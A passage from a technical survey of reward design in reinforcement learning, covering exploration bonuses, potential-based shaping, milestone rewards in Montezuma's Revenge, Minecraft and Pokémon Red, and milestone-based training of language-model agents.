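Such a map is impractical when novelty is measured over all of training. The RND reward for a screen depends on the predictor's current weights, which depend on everything the agent has seen. The reward for the same screen therefore shrinks during training, and the agent's value estimates must keep changing to match. Burda and colleagues use separate value estimates for the score and the exploration reward, partly for this reason. This also lets them discount the two differently. They got the best performance with γ = 0.999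 for the score and 0.99 for the exploration reward, which correspond to effective horizons of 1,000 and 100 steps.

### Montezuma's Revenge as the test case

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. The player climbs through 24 rooms on the first level, avoiding skulls and lasers and opening doors with single-use keys. Pseudo-counts brought the first large advance. According to OpenAI, an agent that used them in 2016 explored 15 rooms and averaged about 3,700 points.

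Random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, averaged 8,152 points on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after nearly two billion frames of play. The human average is 4,753, and PPO without an exploration reward scored 2,497. One longer RND run visited all 24 rooms of the first level and finished it.

The RND agent still failed at long-range planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens any one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent therefore has to save two keys by walking past doors that would reward it immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the exploration reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the points lost, so the agent only rarely stumbled on this strategy.

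Go-Explore, introduced in *Go-Explore* (2019) and developed further by Ecoffet and colleagues, made a bigger jump by no longer paying the agent for novelty. It keeps an archive of *cells*, groups of similar game states, and stores the best route it has found to each. It then repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it, by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
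3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace a stored route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

Go-Explore's archive prevents detachment. It also returns the agent exactly to an archived state before exploration starts, which prevents what Ecoffet and colleagues call *derailment*, where random actions keep the agent from getting back to the frontier. An ordinary agent takes random actions along the whole route. If the frontier is 200 moves away and 5% of the agent's moves are random, it completes the route without a random move about once in 28,000 attempts.

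The loop produces fixed routes, which fail as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore trained a policy on the routes, using a version of Salimans and Chen's method of starting episodes partway through a successful run. During this training they made the game unpredictable with *sticky actions*, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the previous button press instead of making the chosen one.

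The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points when the cells were made from shrunken screenshots, and 1,731,645 when they were made from the room, the position, the level and the keys held. The second average is above the human record of 1.2 million. Most of the difference came from specifying which facts about the game matter.

A robot experiment in the same work compares two search methods that use the same measure of novelty. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and the task gave a reward only for success. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves. A count-based agent that used the same cells found none, even with 50 times as many frames. It earned exploration rewards for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably.

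*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduces GowU, a method that uses novelty to decide where to search next, without training a policy to maximise it. GowU runs 128 copies of the game in four groups, and each copy plays short bursts of mostly repeated random actions. When a copy dies, it restarts from the surviving copy in its group with the highest score. Ties go to the copy with the largest error under random network distillation (RND), a novelty measure from 2018. From time to time, the whole group jumps to its best copy. When Mhammedi and Cohan broke ties at random instead of by RND error, the search never finished the first level.

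| Method | Average score | Restores saved game states? | Uses facts about the game in its novelty measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity (predicting the next screen) | 400 | No | No |
| PPO, no exploration reward | 2,497 | No | No |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | about 3,700 | No | No |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | No | No |
| Go-Explore, screenshot cells | 43,791 | Yes | No |
| GowU (2026) | 196,312 | Yes | No |
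| Go-Explore, room and key cells | 1,731,645 | Yes | Yes |

The scores come from different training budgets. GowU's search used 400 million frames per run and found routes worth 98,249 points on average, but training a policy on those routes took another 15 to 20 billion frames. Even so, the large gains since 2018 have come from returning to earlier states at will, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world. In the comparison by Mhammedi and Cohan, the best method that trains on an exploration reward and never restores a saved state averages about 14,500 points. Researchers also still supply game knowledge. *TopoExplore* (2026) builds its cells for this game from the level, room, keys and position in the emulator's memory.

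Better search also uncovers loopholes in the score. Mhammedi and Cohan discovered a bug in the middle room of each level. If the agent jumps from a rope onto the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the agent can repeat the trick forever without leaving the level. They had to treat the trick as a death to keep the search from getting stuck. The loop needs no shaping reward because it comes from the game's own score, which is only a stand-in for progress.

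### The noisy TV

A prediction can be wrong because the situation is new or because the outcome is unpredictable. In the *noisy TV* problem, an agent finds a source of randomness, such as a screen of static, and stays there because each new image earns a reward. OpenAI's researchers put a television that played random channels in a simulated maze, and a curious agent stopped in front of it.

The curiosity agent ran into a version of the noisy-TV problem in Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions, an agent at the edge of a room cannot know whether its next step will carry it through the door. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, earning reward from a prediction error that training could not remove. This is why it scored only 400. Forbes and colleagues, in their 2024 work on intrinsic motivation, also mention an early Pokémon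 agent that had the same problem with the game's animated scenery.

RND removes one cause of this, because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor could in principle learn it exactly. OpenAI's claim that this makes RND "immune" to the noisy TV was too strong, because each frame of static is a screen that the predictor has never trained on, and the predictor may take a very long time to become accurate on all of them. Mhammedi and Cohan, who rely on RND, acknowledge that it can keep assigning high novelty to random observations.

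Hou and colleagues measured the harm that noise does to exploration in Mountain Car, a small driving task. They removed the task's usual rewards and placed three reward points at random. They then divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 boxes and recorded the share each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

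| Exploration reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, with learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Distance from states earlier in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The last row is the paper's own method, *learning progress monitoring*, which rewards the agent for how much its predictor has improved rather than for how wrong the predictor is. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The exploration reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error. Updates don't make static more predictable, so the agent earns about zero reward for observing it.

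The method lost the least coverage under noise, but it started with less coverage than three of the others. With five runs per method, its lead over the disagreement reward is also well within the spread between runs. On Montezuma's Revenge, it earned meaningful rewards within 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. This is evidence that it starts faster, but not that it reaches a higher final score.

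Whether count-based rewards work depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the whole screen, an agent watching static gets the maximum reward indefinitely, because every frame is new and has a count of 1. Static has no effect when the state is the agent's position, so a new-tile reward gives nothing to an agent that stands still and watches an animation. Similarly, static could fill Go-Explore's archive if the archive stored screenshots, but not if it stored rooms. The drawback of using position is that someone has to decide in advance that it matters. A tile reward gives nothing for a new conversation or a new item on a tile the agent has already visited.

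RND agents also behave in a way that resembles the noisy TV problem. Once they have collected the rewards they can reach reliably, they start jumping back and forth over skulls and stepping between lasers. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that it happens because agents rarely survive long in dangerous places, so those places stay rare in the predictor's training data and continue to give exploration rewards.

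### Making exploration rewards policy-invariant

These problems all arise because an exploration reward can make a worse policy look better. Potential-based shaping prevents that, but its potential normally depends on the state alone. The 2024 work on intrinsic motivation extended the theorem to potentials that depend on anything, including the whole history of training, as long as the part left after the terms cancel doesn't depend on the action the agent is choosing.

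*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), which automatically converts any exploration reward into a potential-based one. PBIM gives the rewards as usual, then cancels them with a deduction on the last step of the episode, so they add exactly zero to the agent's discounted return, whatever it did. The deduction has to be larger than the sum of the rewards because it comes later and is discounted more. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on each of the first three steps, the rewards are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at the start. If the episode ends on the next step, the deduction has to be 2.71/0.9³ ≈ 3.72.

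In two small grid worlds, PBIM kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. It fails in long games because the deduction grows as 1/γᵀ, where T is the length of the episode. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, with episodes of up to 4,500 steps and γ = 0.99 for the exploration reward, and found deductions of around 10¹⁹. The agent stopped moving almost at once and never scored a point. The paper reports only one run of each version, but deductions this large make a different outcome unlikely. At γ = 0.997, PBIM would deduct about 56 billion from a Pokémon Red agent's reward at the end of a 10,000-step episode for a single 0.005 tile reward collected at the beginning.

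*Generalised reward matching* (GRM) avoids the explosion by subtracting each reward sooner. After a delay of D steps, it subtracts the reward multiplied by 1/γᴰ. A delay as long as the episode gives PBIM, and a delay of zero cancels the reward immediately. GRM also worked in the grid worlds. On Montezuma's Revenge, the best delay was a single step, and even then GRM scored significantly below plain RND over ten runs.

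This result isn't surprising given what both methods guarantee. If every exploration reward comes with an equal and opposite charge, then an agent with accurate value estimates has no reason to prefer an action that leads somewhere new. Any push towards exploration has to come from estimates that have not yet caught up with the charge, and a delay of one step leaves little time for that. (Both methods also require that the reward for a step not depend on later actions, and that episodes end.)

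Forbes and colleagues (2025) also tried the fading approach of Behboudian and colleagues, reducing the weight on the RND reward until it reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well early on, but its performance fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. In this game, the agent seems to need the exploration reward to keep scoring, not only to get started.

*Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS) changes an exploration reward only when that reward would reverse a choice. It needs separate estimates of future score and future exploration reward. If an action is worse than the policy's average for the score, ADOPS lowers the exploration reward until the action also looks worse overall. If the action is at least as good as average for the score, ADOPS raises the exploration reward where necessary to keep the action from looking worse overall.

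Suppose the policy's expected return from the current state is 10 in score and 2 in exploration reward, for a total of 12. A detour would yield 9 in score, an exploration reward of 3 now, and 1.5 in discounted exploration reward later, for a total of 13.5, so the agent would take the detour and lose a point of score. ADOPS cuts the immediate reward from 3 to just under 1.5, which brings the total just below 12. If the immediate reward had been 1, the total would have been 11.5 and ADOPS would not have changed it. Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS lets exploration rewards favor some actions over others, as long as they don't lead the agent to choose a lower-scoring action.

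On Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than plain RND over 20 runs each. Only the version that phases in the correction gradually, because value estimates are poor early in training, was significantly better (p = 0.038). This is fairly weak evidence, since three versions were tested. The guarantee also applies only once training has converged and the agent's value estimates are accurate. Early in a long game, an agent that has never found the distant reward will estimate its value at about zero, so ADOPS would treat a detour needed to reach it as worthless for the score.

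Some of the differences may come from the size of the exploration reward rather than its form. The fading method did well while it was still close to plain RND with a slightly lower weight, and a version of ADOPS that started with half the usual weight learned fastest. Burda and colleagues used a weight of 1 and reported no other values.

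## Rewards for milestones

Rewarding milestones, unlike rewarding exploration, requires the designer to know at least part of the route through the game and to choose which steps along it to reward. It also matters how the program detects a milestone, whether it is rewarded once or every time, whether the agent must reach it to finish the game, and whether it counts only after certain other milestones.

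### Detection, repetition, detours and order

A program usually detects a milestone by a trace it leaves, such as an event flag in Pokémon Red's memory, and the agent may be able to produce that trace in an unintended way. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, players normally turn logs into planks and planks into sticks. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, rewarded an agent for each of these items. A version that learned from scratch occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. Detection can also miss a real success. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, found that an existing Minecraft test ended the episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it had picked up the diamond and earned the reward.

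If an agent is rewarded every time it reaches a milestone, it can collect unlimited reward wherever it can undo and repeat the step, for instance by closing and reopening a door. Rewarding each milestone once per episode prevents this, but gives the agent nothing for repeats that the task requires. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds, for example, and only the first would be rewarded. Baker and colleagues compromised by rewarding most items up to a cap, such as 20 planks. If each plank gave a reward of 1, the planks together would be worth 20 times as much as the single crafting table the agent also needs, and it might neglect the table. So they divided the reward by the cap, and each plank gave 1/20.

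Rewarding optional milestones encourages detours, but rewarding only mandatory ones can leave long gaps between rewards. After making an iron pickaxe, people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, which multiplies a reward 10,000 actions away by about 0.00005. They also rewarded coal and torches, which people find useful on the way, but the agent rarely placed the torches or burned the coal as fuel.

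If milestones earn rewards in any order, the agent can be rewarded for a step that is not useful yet, but a reward scheme that requires a fixed order can withhold reward from an equally good route. For example, in one simplified Minecraft task, the agent needs both iron and wood to build a bridge and can collect them in either order.

Some software offers these choices as settings. MiniHack is a toolkit for building small dungeon tasks, and its documentation page *Reward Function* describes events that the designer can make repeatable, sequential or necessary for ending the episode. In its example, the agent gets 1 for eating an apple or 2 for wielding a dagger, and either event ends the episode. With γ = 0.997, an agent next to the apple gets a higher discounted return by eating it if the dagger is more than 230 steps further away.

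### What a one-off bonus does to the return

Suppose the agent reaches a milestone at step t, counting from 0, and receives a one-time bonus w. The bonus adds γᵗw to the return. This amount is smaller when the agent reaches the milestone later, so the agent has a reason to reach it early.

The agent also has a reason to leave its route for an optional milestone. Let V be the return it expects if it carries on without stopping. A detour gives it the bonus after k steps and delays everything else by d steps, so the detour pays if

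γᵏw > (1 − γᵈ)V

Suppose γ = 0.997 and a 100-step detour gives a bonus of 2 at its halfway point. The discounted bonus is 1.72, and the delay loses the agent 0.26V, where V is the discounted value of continuing without the detour. The agent therefore gains from the detour if V is below about 6.6. Even a final reward of 100 has a discounted value of only 5 when it is 1,000 steps away, so the agent would postpone it for a bonus of 2. One such detour does little harm, but a long game may offer hundreds, and the agent may then run out of time.

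The potential-based version sets Φ to 0 before the milestone and to w afterwards. Reaching the milestone pays γw − 0 = γw. At every later step the potential stays at w, so the agent receives γw − w = −(1 − γ)w. With w = 2 and γ = 0.997, it gets 1.994 at once and then loses 0.006 a step. The discounted total is

γᵗ × γw − (1 − γ)w × (γᵗ⁺¹ + γᵗ⁺² + …) = γᵗ⁺¹w − γᵗ⁺¹w = 0

If the episode ends, the last step removes the whole potential w, and the total is still zero. An optional milestone therefore adds nothing to the return, no matter when the agent reaches it. It can still help early in training, before the agent's estimates account for the later deductions.

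### Writing the order down

A *reward machine* is a small diagram of a task's stages that the program follows while the agent plays. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of stages, a starting stage, a set of final stages, a rule for moving between stages, and a rule for the reward. After each action, the program checks which events on a list have just happened, such as "took the key". It then uses these events and the current stage to determine the next stage and the reward.

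If the agent has to get a key, open a door and reach the exit, the stages are "no key", "has key", "door open" and "finished". Reaching the door without the key doesn't change the stage. As with the four flags, the agent has to observe the stage as well as the screen. If two steps can come in either order, the diagram branches and joins again. A reward machine can count up to a fixed cap by having a stage for each number, but it can't count without limit, so it can't express an exploration reward of 1/√n.

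The stages can also be used to define potentials. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential to a constant times the number of sub-goals the agent has reached in order. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the reward machine as a small game in which each change of stage takes one step. They compute the best return from each stage and use the negative of that return as the potential.

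Suppose the level takes six steps, the exit gives a reward of 4 and γ is 0.9. The best returns from the three unfinished stages of the machine are 3.24, 3.6 and 4. A chest sits beside the path between the key and the door, and opening it adds two steps. In the first column of rewards below, the key, the door and the chest each give a one-off bonus of 1. In the second, each adds 1 to the potential. In the third, the chest is not part of the machine.

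| Step | One-off bonuses | Potential from counting | Potential from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2. Take the key | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3. Walk | 0 | −0.1 | 0.36 |
| 4. Open the door | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5. Walk | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 6. Reach the exit | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| **Return, direct route** | 3.99 | 2.36 | 5.60 |
| **Return, with the chest** | 4.21 | 1.91 | 5.15 |

Opening the chest is the better policy with one-off bonuses, but with either potential function the direct route is better by 0.45, the same margin as when only the exit gives a reward.

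With the machine's potentials, the agent gets nothing for taking the key or opening the door, but it gets a small reward for every step between them, even if it stands still. This is risky for an agent whose estimates start at zero, as in the corridor. Toro Icarte and colleagues started their tables of Q-values at 2 instead, and on small grids the shaping helped both ordinary Q-learning and their best method. By Wiewiora's equivalence, when the task gives a reward of 1 at the end, adding this shaping is the same as leaving it out and starting each estimate at 2 minus the computed return, which is between 1 and 2. Those estimates are closer to the true values than 2 is, which may be part of why the shaping helped. In a harder task with neural networks, the same shaping made every method perform worse.

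Okudo and Yamada's results show how much the form of the potential matters. They asked people for two sub-goals in a grid of four rooms. With these sub-goals, the agent took 36 episodes on average to get its route down to 50 steps, compared with 54 episodes without shaping. Random sub-goals did almost as well, at 38 episodes, probably because about 65% of randomly chosen squares lay on a best route anyway. A naive version, which gave a square a potential only while the agent stood on it, took 376 episodes. The agent earned a reward for arriving at the sub-goal and lost it on the next step, which discouraged it from moving on. Only the naive version's slower learning was statistically significant.

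Toro Icarte and colleagues got better results by using the reward machine's structure directly. If an agent reaches an office without the coffee it should deliver, their method also records the reward the same walk would have earned at every other stage of the task, including when the agent has the coffee. The agent therefore learns the way to the office before it first finds coffee.

They also tried training a separate policy for each change of stage. These policies learned faster at first but often settled on worse behavior, because each one reached its own sub-goal as quickly as possible and ignored what came next. In the coffee task, the agent went to the nearest coffee machine even when another one made the whole trip shorter. A simulated robot that had to run back and forth between two points overshot each one at full speed before it could turn. It completed about 6 laps, compared with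 9 for the agent that learned the task as a whole.

### The route to a diamond

To get a diamond in Minecraft, players first cut logs and make planks, sticks and a crafting table. They then make a wooden pickaxe to mine cobblestone, and a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore. They smelt the ore in a furnace to make an iron pickaxe, which they need to mine diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second.

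Two well-known agents learned this route from milestone rewards. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained the *Video PreTraining* (VPT) agent to make a diamond pickaxe, and Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to collect a diamond (*Nature*, 2025).

| | VPT agent | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per milestone | 1 for wood and stone items, 2 for coal items, 4 for iron, 8 for diamond, each divided by the number needed | 1 for each of 12 items |
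| Repeats | Up to a cap, with no cap on diamonds and diamond pickaxes | Once per episode |
| Human data | About 70,000 hours of online video and 1,962 hours of recorded play | None |
| Controls | The mouse and keyboard controls people use | Ready-made crafting actions and easier block breaking |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.8 billion frames | 100 million steps |
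| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% |
| Episodes with a diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | Not part of the task |

The two sets of results don't show which reward design is better, because the projects also differ in almost every other way. The comparisons within each project are more informative.

Baker and colleagues first paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They trained a network on these recordings to infer a player's actions from video. They used this network to label the online videos, and then trained a policy to imitate the players. Finally, they trained this policy by reinforcement learning on the milestone rewards.

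Without the imitation, the milestone rewards were almost useless. Collecting one log takes about 60 consecutive presses of the attack button, which a random player that presses it half the time would manage about once in a billion billion attempts. An agent that started from the general imitation policy averaged a total reward of about 13, and learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces. It never learned to smelt the iron. An agent that had also imitated videos of the early game averaged 25 and made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes. The milestone rewards were the same in all these runs, so the difference came from what the agent could already do. (There was only one run of each.)

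The agent could also lose skills before they earned any reward. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy. Without it, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The researchers suspect that it forgot how to make later items while learning to collect the early ones.

They also describe their own reward as sometimes *deceptive*, because the fastest way to one milestone can make the next one harder. After making a wooden pickaxe, the agent gets cobblestone fastest by digging straight down. But this leaves the crafting table behind, and the agent needs one to make a stone pickaxe. Picking up the table first takes a few seconds. The total reward for cobblestone is 1, and at γ = 0.999 a delay of 60 actions reduces its value by less than 0.06. The stone pickaxe adds another 1, so the best policy would probably take the table.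 An agent that has never made a stone pickaxe hasn't learned this, and its experience so far favors digging.

The agent also made a diamond pickaxe in only about one in eight of the episodes in which it got a diamond. People who tried the same task got a diamond in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%, or four in five of the episodes with a diamond. One possible reason for the agent's low rate is that it received a reward of 8/3 for every further diamond, whether or not it used the diamond to make anything. Another is that the pickaxe takes three diamonds and a crafting table within ten minutes. Baker and colleagues didn't test a version that capped the diamond reward.

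DreamerV3 learned without human data partly because its controls were easier. It also learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of play. Its observations include the largest number of each item it has held in the episode, so the policy has a record of the milestones it has already reached. Its reward fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and rose by 0.01 for each heart it regained, so getting hurt and healing again gave no net reward.

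All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end only one episode in 250 produced one. With the same milestone rewards, DreamerV3 averaged a total reward of 9.1, while PPO averaged 5.1 and never found a diamond. The discount factor was 0.997, as in Pokémon Red, but in Minecraft the effective horizon covers only about 17 seconds of play. At the start of an episode, the reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away is discounted to about 5 × 10⁻³² of its full value, so the agent could only have learned the route from one milestone to the next.

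Milestones can also serve as instructions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, a later agent that learned from recorded play without practising in the game. In the diamond test, a fixed sequence of prompts specified which task it should do next.

### Milestones for language-model agents

Researchers now use milestones to train language models on tasks that take many steps, such as finding a product on a shopping site. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. GRPO then compares each attempt's final reward with the group's average and gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the model does the first half correctly and then fails, training makes the correct actions less likely too.

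In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language agents on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating an object. Between 39% and 47% of attempts completed at least one milestone but failed the task, so they got a final reward of zero. At the worst point in training, over 40% of the actions that the model repeated in identical situations got a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another.

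Their method, BEACON, cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones. It detects these from changes the environment reports, such as the model picking up an object. If the model completes a milestone at step m, an action at an earlier step t in that segment gets

r = R × 0.95^(m − t)

where R is the milestone reward. Actions after the last completed milestone get nothing. BEACON then subtracts the average reward per step in the same segment, taken over all attempts that reached that milestone, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

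The subtraction matters because the formula alone gives a larger total reward to slower segments. With R = 1, a segment of 5 actions receives 4.5 in total and one of 10 actions receives 8.0. If these are the only two attempts, the average reward per step is 0.85. After the subtraction, the quick segment totals 0.26 and the slow one −0.51, so training favors the quick one.

The success rates below are for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. GiGPO, a 2025 method, compares actions taken in the same situation in different attempts.

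| Method | ALFWorld, long tasks | ScienceWorld (virtual experiments) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.4% | 10.9% | 51.5% |
| GRPO | 53.5% | 21.1% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 79.5% | 25.8% | 65.0% |
| BEACON | 92.9% | 45.3% | 75.6% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO on long ALFWorld tasks was smaller but still large (90.0% against 64.7%). A task counts as long if its shortest solution takes more than seven actions, a threshold far below Minecraft's 24,000.

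BEACON also assumes that how the agent reaches a milestone hardly matters. This seems reasonable for picking up an object in ALFWorld. It would be wrong for collecting cobblestone in Minecraft, where the agent could finish the segment quickly but leave the crafting table behind. Only the part of the advantage that depends on the final result could correct that, and in a very long game the agent may never reach the final result.

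BEACON needs an environment that reports milestones. *MileGPO* (2026) presents a method that infers them from the model's own attempts instead. The method looks for situations that recur in successful attempts and traps that recur in failed ones. Since a successful attempt can include useless steps, the method doesn't treat every situation on a successful path as progress. The paper attributes the method's gains to this selectiveness.

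### Milestones as a score

Milestones can also measure an agent's progress without being used to train it. The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition for agents that play Pokémon, uses them this way. A badly chosen milestone makes the competition's ranking less informative, but it changes an agent's behavior only if someone trains the agent on the score.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) records how many frames language models need to reach each milestone in Pokémon Blue, the sister version of Pokémon Red. Claude Opus 5 won the first gym badge after 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 and Grok 4.6 after 477,140, while the human record is about 40,435. A test that measured only whether they won the badge would have given all three models the same score. Kimi K3 stalled much earlier, at the point where the player receives the Pokédex, an electronic catalogue of Pokémon.

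Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses a similar timeline for a full game of Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the game, and the model became Champion after 813 hours. He changed the software around the model during the run to address difficulties, so the timeline reflects both the model's ability and his improvements. He kept the software fixed for a second run.

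## How the Pokémon Red agents were rewarded

To become Champion in Pokémon Red, the player must beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge, and then a final group of trainers, the Elite Four. *The Pokémon Environment* also lists the obstacles in between. Some paths stay closed until the player teaches a Pokémon to use Cut, Surf or Strength outside battle, and others until the player finds a particular item. For example, a guard at Saffron City lets the player through only in exchange for a drink.

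The player can choose the order of some parts of the game. After beating the second gym leader and getting Cut, the player can go on to the third leader, the fourth, or the hideout of Team Rocket, the game's villains. Other parts have a fixed order. The player must beat Team Rocket's boss in the hideout to get a device called the Silph Scope, then use it on a ghost in Lavender Tower. Rescuing an old man there leads to the Pokéflute, which wakes a sleeping Pokémon on the way to Surf.

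### New screens and total levels

The programmer Peter Whidden presented his Pokémon agent in a video, *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, each training session covered two hours of game time, which the emulator ran in about six minutes, and Whidden ran 40 sessions at once. The agent played for 50,000 hours in total.

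Whidden first rewarded exploration by giving the agent a point whenever the screen looked noticeably different from the screens it had already seen. This was enough to get it out of its home town and through a forest to the city with the first gym. Whidden wanted the agent to find new places, but it also stopped to watch water, because the slight animation kept changing the pixels and earning it points.

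Whidden later replaced the comparison of screens with a reward for reaching new map coordinates, as he notes on the page for his code (PWhiddy, *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*). This ended the reward for watching water and may also have helped in Mt. Moon, the cave between the first two gyms. Its passages look alike, so a reward for new-looking screens gives the agent little for reaching new ground there. The first agent never found its way out, while the later version reaches Cerulean City on the far side. But Whidden made other changes at the same time, so the improvement may not come from the exploration reward alone.

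With only the exploration reward, the agent ran away from every battle, because battles took time it could have spent reaching new screens and winning them earned nothing. Whidden therefore added a reward based on the total level of the agent's *party*, the Pokémon it carries. A Pokémon's level rises as it wins battles, and a newly caught Pokémon adds its own level to the total, so the agent began to fight and catch Pokémon.

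The level reward caused a new problem at Pokémon Centers, where the player can heal the party and store Pokémon in a computer. While pressing buttons at one of these computers, the agent deposited a few Pokémon, which sharply lowered the total level. After that it avoided Pokémon Centers, and so stopped healing its party, until Whidden revised the rewards again. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden as saying that a single such loss was enough to make the agent avoid the centers in all later games.

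The same reward led the agent to repeatedly buy a Magikarp, a nearly useless fish, from a salesman who charges a very high price for it. The Magikarp is at level 5, so buying it immediately raised the total by five. GamesRadar reports that the agent bought it more than 10,000 times over the course of training. The agent earned as much for those five levels as for five levels its strongest Pokémon gained in battle, although only the levels gained in battle would help much against a gym leader.

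Some of what the agent learned worked only under the same starting conditions. For example, it always took the same odd-looking path from its home town to the first wild Pokémon. Whidden worked out that this exact sequence of button presses guaranteed that the agent would catch the Pokémon with one ball, because the game's random numbers came out the same way each time.

Neither reward indicated which attack to use. Brock, the first gym leader, has rock-type Pokémon that most attacks barely hurt. The agent discovered how to beat him only in a session where its Squirtle had used up every move except Bubblebeam, a water attack that works well against rock types.

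### Would a potential have kept the agent healing?

The sudden loss at the computer indicates how Whidden calculated the level reward. If he had paid the agent in proportion to its total level at every step, a deposit would have made all the later payments a little smaller, without any single large loss. A large loss on one step suggests that the agent received the *change* in the total:

reward = w × (total level now − total level one step earlier)

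where w is the weight on levels. This is already close to potential-based shaping. If the potential Φ is w times the total level, the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based formula with the discount factor left out.

Suppose w is 1, γ is 0.997, and the party has three Pokémon at levels 12, 6 and 4, for a total of 22. The agent deposits the two weaker ones, lowering the total to 12. The table shows how its reward then differs from that of an agent that keeps all three and otherwise plays identically.

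| Form of the level reward | On the step of the deposit | On each later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in total level | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Potential-based | −9.97 | +0.03 | 0 |

The potential-based form subtracts 0.3% of the potential from the reward on every step. After the deposit, this deduction is therefore 0.03 smaller per step, and over time the difference makes up for the whole loss.

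This would probably not have prevented the avoidance. The agent still loses almost 10 on the step when it makes the deposit, and the savings take about 231 steps to offset half of that loss. Accurate value estimates would include the later savings, but an agent that has just made its first deposit has not yet experienced them.

Avoiding Pokémon Centers was also not the best policy under the reward Whidden actually used, because an agent could walk in, heal its party and leave without touching the computer or losing any reward. The policy-invariance theorem concerns which policies are best, so it doesn't rule out mistakes that an agent makes while learning. The agent probably avoided the Centers because its neural network lowered its value estimates for everything that resembled the place where it had lost reward, including the healing counter. Once the agent stopped going in, it collected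 no experience that could correct those estimates.

A more direct fix is to reward the agent only when its total level exceeds the highest total it has reached in the episode. Depositing a Pokémon then brings no immediate penalty. The agent loses some later reward, because its smaller party has to get back to a total of 22 before new levels earn reward again, but that loss is spread out and the agent can avoid it by withdrawing the Pokémon.

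Of the two fixes, only the highest-total rule still gives the agent a reason to buy the Magikarp, because the agent keeps the full 5 whenever the purchase sets a new record. Under the potential-based form, the agent gets 4.985 for the purchase and then loses 0.015 on every later step, which adds up to zero.

### Rewards for the whole game

In early 2025, David Rubinstein and colleagues reported on the forum Hacker News that they had trained an agent that beats the whole game (*Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters*, 2025). The agent learned with PPO, and its policy has about 5 million parameters, according to *RL Algorithm and Policy*. Training takes between 7 hours and a week. In the forum discussion, one reply reports a test in which random button presses never got the player out of the first town in billions of steps.

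Most of the milestones came from the game itself. Pokémon Red records the player's progress in 320 bytes (2,560 bits) of memory. Many of these bits are *event flags*, which the game switches from 0 to 1 when something happens, such as the player beating a trainer. When the player enters an area, the game reads the flags, which determine what it loads there.

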